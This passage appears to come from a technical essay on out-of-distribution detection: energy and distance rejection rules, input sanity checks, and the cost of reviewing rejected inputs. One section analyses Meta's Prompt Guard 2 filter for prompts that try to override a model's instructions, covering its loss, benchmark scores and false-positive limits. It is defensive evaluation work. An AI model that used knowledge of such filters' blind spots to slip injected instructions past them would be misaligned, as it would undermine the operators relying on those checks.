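max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(z))²

Energy training separates the two groups only if m_in is lower than m_out. Rashid and colleagues used it as a baseline, but for MNIST they set m_in to −3.6 and m_out to −25.0. With those limits, an input with an energy of −10 incurs no penalty in either group. Their limits for Fashion-MNIST and SVHN were also in the wrong order, perhaps because they chose the settings by accuracy on ordinary images. These three results probably understate what energy training can do.

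For both CIFAR datasets, Rashid and colleagues' limits were in the right order, but all the noise at a scale of 10,000 still passed. The energy is always below minus the largest logit, so if that logit grows without bound, the energy falls without bound, and the noise counts as more ordinary than any real photograph under the rule.

### Distance to known classes

Distance rules, such as the prototype rule, reject inputs whose features are far from those of every known class. Very large inputs usually produce distant features, so these rules handle them well. Rashid and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to a standard network's features and rejected inputs in regions of low density. This rejected all the noise at a scale of 10,000.

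On MNIST, the same density rule did badly on noise with valid pixel values. It let through 97.5% of smoothed noise and 81.3% of uniform noise, compared with 0.0% and 14.1% for plain softmax. The network apparently mapped much of this noise close to the digits. But on SVHN the rule stopped all the uniform noise, while softmax let through 33.5%.

Unfamiliar inputs can also land among the known classes. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues argue that distances can't reliably separate such inputs from ordinary ones. They instead add random noise to the network's weights several times and measure how much the average prediction changes. On their industrial data, predictions for known inputs changed more, so they reject inputs whose predictions barely change. But the rejection threshold was 13.0 on one dataset and 4.5 on another, so operators would have to tune it for each system.

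Spreading the known classes further apart to improve a distance rule can make the rule more likely to accept unknown inputs. Suppose features are directions on a circle, there are six classes, and the rule accepts anything within 30 degrees of a class prototype. If the six prototypes span a 60-degree arc, the rule accepts 120 of the 360 degrees. If training spreads them evenly around the circle, it accepts every direction.

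Sharma and colleagues give this explanation for why their traffic classifier rejected unknown applications better without the class-separating objectives. They measured separation as the average similarity within classes minus the average similarity between classes. This measure had a correlation of −0.88 with the prototype rule's AUROC, so networks with better-separated classes tended to be worse at rejecting unknown traffic.

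The effect also depends on how tightly each class clusters. If training spread the six classes apart but also tightened them, so that the rule needed to accept only 10 degrees on either side of each prototype, it would still accept 120 degrees in total. With only five versions of the network, a correlation of −0.88 is compatible with a true value from about zero to −0.99. The correlation is a good reason to test rejection separately from accuracy, but not to avoid separating classes in general.

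### Meta's prompt filter

Prompt Guard 2, a released security product, applies the energy idea. Its two small filters label text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override the model's earlier instructions, and as benign otherwise. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, training combines cross-entropy with a penalty for large negative energy on benign prompts.

This differs from Liu and colleagues' training, which lowers the energy of ordinary inputs. A large negative energy means at least one logit is large, so Meta's penalty stops the network from growing more and more confident about benign prompts it has already learned. Meta says this discourages overfitting to those prompts and makes text similar to known attacks reliably score highest, even in unfamiliar settings. The penalty applies only to benign training prompts, so it would improve results on random strings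 only if its effect carried over to them.

These are Meta's own figures from a private benchmark, built from datasets not used in training:

| Model | AUROC, English | AUROC, several languages | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 0.995 | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 0.942 | 88.7% |

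Meta attributes the rise from 21.2% to 97.5% to the new loss. But it also expanded the training data, changed how the filter splits text into fragments, and dropped a broad category of attack that it had found impractical. The model card includes no comparison that changes only the loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the energy penalty.

A 1% false positive rate can still produce many false alarms. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 1,000 are attacks, the larger model would catch 975 of them and flag 9,990 benign prompts, so only 8.9% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. Long documents add to the problem because the filter reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless document of ten segments would have a 9.6% chance of triggering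 at least one.

The 1% false positive rate is measured on the benchmark's benign prompts. The model card gives no rate for random strings, and Meta warns that a different mix of benign and malicious inputs can affect detection. One sign of this is the smaller model's lower score across several languages, which Meta attributes to a lack of multilingual text in the underlying model's training data.

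An operator can measure the missing false positive rates by running the filter on the kinds of harmless text the service receives, including access keys, log files, encoded data and less common languages, with random strings as a separate group. Meta recommends fine-tuning on the application's own prompts to reduce false positives. The operator can check whether this worked by testing the filter on prompts held back from the fine-tuning.

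### Checks before classification

Some noise is easy to recognise without a neural network. In static made of uniformly random pixels, the brightness of each pixel changes by an average of a third of the full range from one frame to the next, while a fixed camera watching an empty corridor produces almost identical frames. A frame with no variation at all suggests a different fault, such as a covered lens or a lost signal. These checks take almost no computation and don't depend on the classifier's confidence.

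For numerical data, a range check can prevent unlimited confidence. If every training value was between 0 and 1 after rescaling, the system can refuse to classify a value of 26 or set it aside for review. Clipping the value to 1 also bounds the input, but hides that the value was unusual. Discarding everything out of range would be a mistake, because a large transfer may be the attack itself.

Checks for randomness work less well on network traffic, because encrypted payloads also look random. Checksums and protocol rules are more useful, since they can identify damaged packets without treating every encrypted connection as noise. In a login system, the server can require proof that the data came from an approved sensor, which would stop an attacker from submitting random vectors directly.

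A failed check should normally create a maintenance request instead of a security alert. Someone then learns the camera is broken, and analysts don't have to look at thousands of frames of static. The security team should know immediately if several cameras fail at once, or if one fails during an incident, since an intruder might have caused the failure.

Hein and colleagues suggest using other sensors or a human check when a classifier receives an unfamiliar input. A different kind of sensor is better than a second detector trained on the same images. A person can recognise static at a glance but can't judge a scrambled payload by looking at it. Human review also needs a reliable way to cancel an alert, as the police response in Baltimore County showed.

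Operators should report the alarm rate on noise separately, because an average can hide it. If a test has 9,900 ordinary benign inputs, of which 0.1% trigger an alarm, and 100 noise inputs, of which 80% do, the combined rate is about 0.9%. That is about nine times the rate on ordinary inputs and one-ninetieth of the rate on noise. Operators should also report the share of each group that the rejection rule sends elsewhere, because a detector can appear to have few false alarms if it leaves most difficult inputs unclassified.

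### What to do with a rejected input

When a login system rejects an input, it denies access and asks the user to try again or use another method. This delays legitimate users and gives attackers no benefit.

A threat detector has no safe default for inputs it can't classify confidently. If it treats them as harmless, a new kind of attack can pass unnoticed. If it raises an alarm for each one, noise will still cause false alarms. Blocking them would stop new attacks, but also new legitimate software.

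The usual research threshold, which keeps 95% of ordinary inputs, would be unworkable in a busy network. On the hypothetical day with a million events, it would reject about 50,000 benign ones, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take over 4,100 hours. Rejecting only about 100 would require a threshold that keeps 99.99% of benign events. That threshold would also let through more OOD inputs, and FPR@95 doesn't measure how many more.

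Suppose such a strict rule rejects 100 ordinary benign events, 800 noise inputs and 5 attacks of a new kind. About 0.55% of the rejected inputs are attacks. If missing an attack costs 100 times as much as investigating a harmless input, investigating a rejected input is worthwhile only if the probability that it is an attack is above about 1%, so the team should not investigate these. If an input check first removes 90% of the noise, 185 rejected inputs remain and 2.7% of them are attacks, which makes them worth investigating. Filtering out noise can therefore help a team find new attacks, even though noise itself does little harm.

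A team won't know in advance what share of rejected inputs are attacks, but it can estimate the share by fully investigating a random sample. If a sample of 300 contains no attacks, the team can be about 95% confident that the true share is below 1%. The estimate holds only while the traffic stays similar, so the team would have to repeat it after a major software update or when attackers change their methods.
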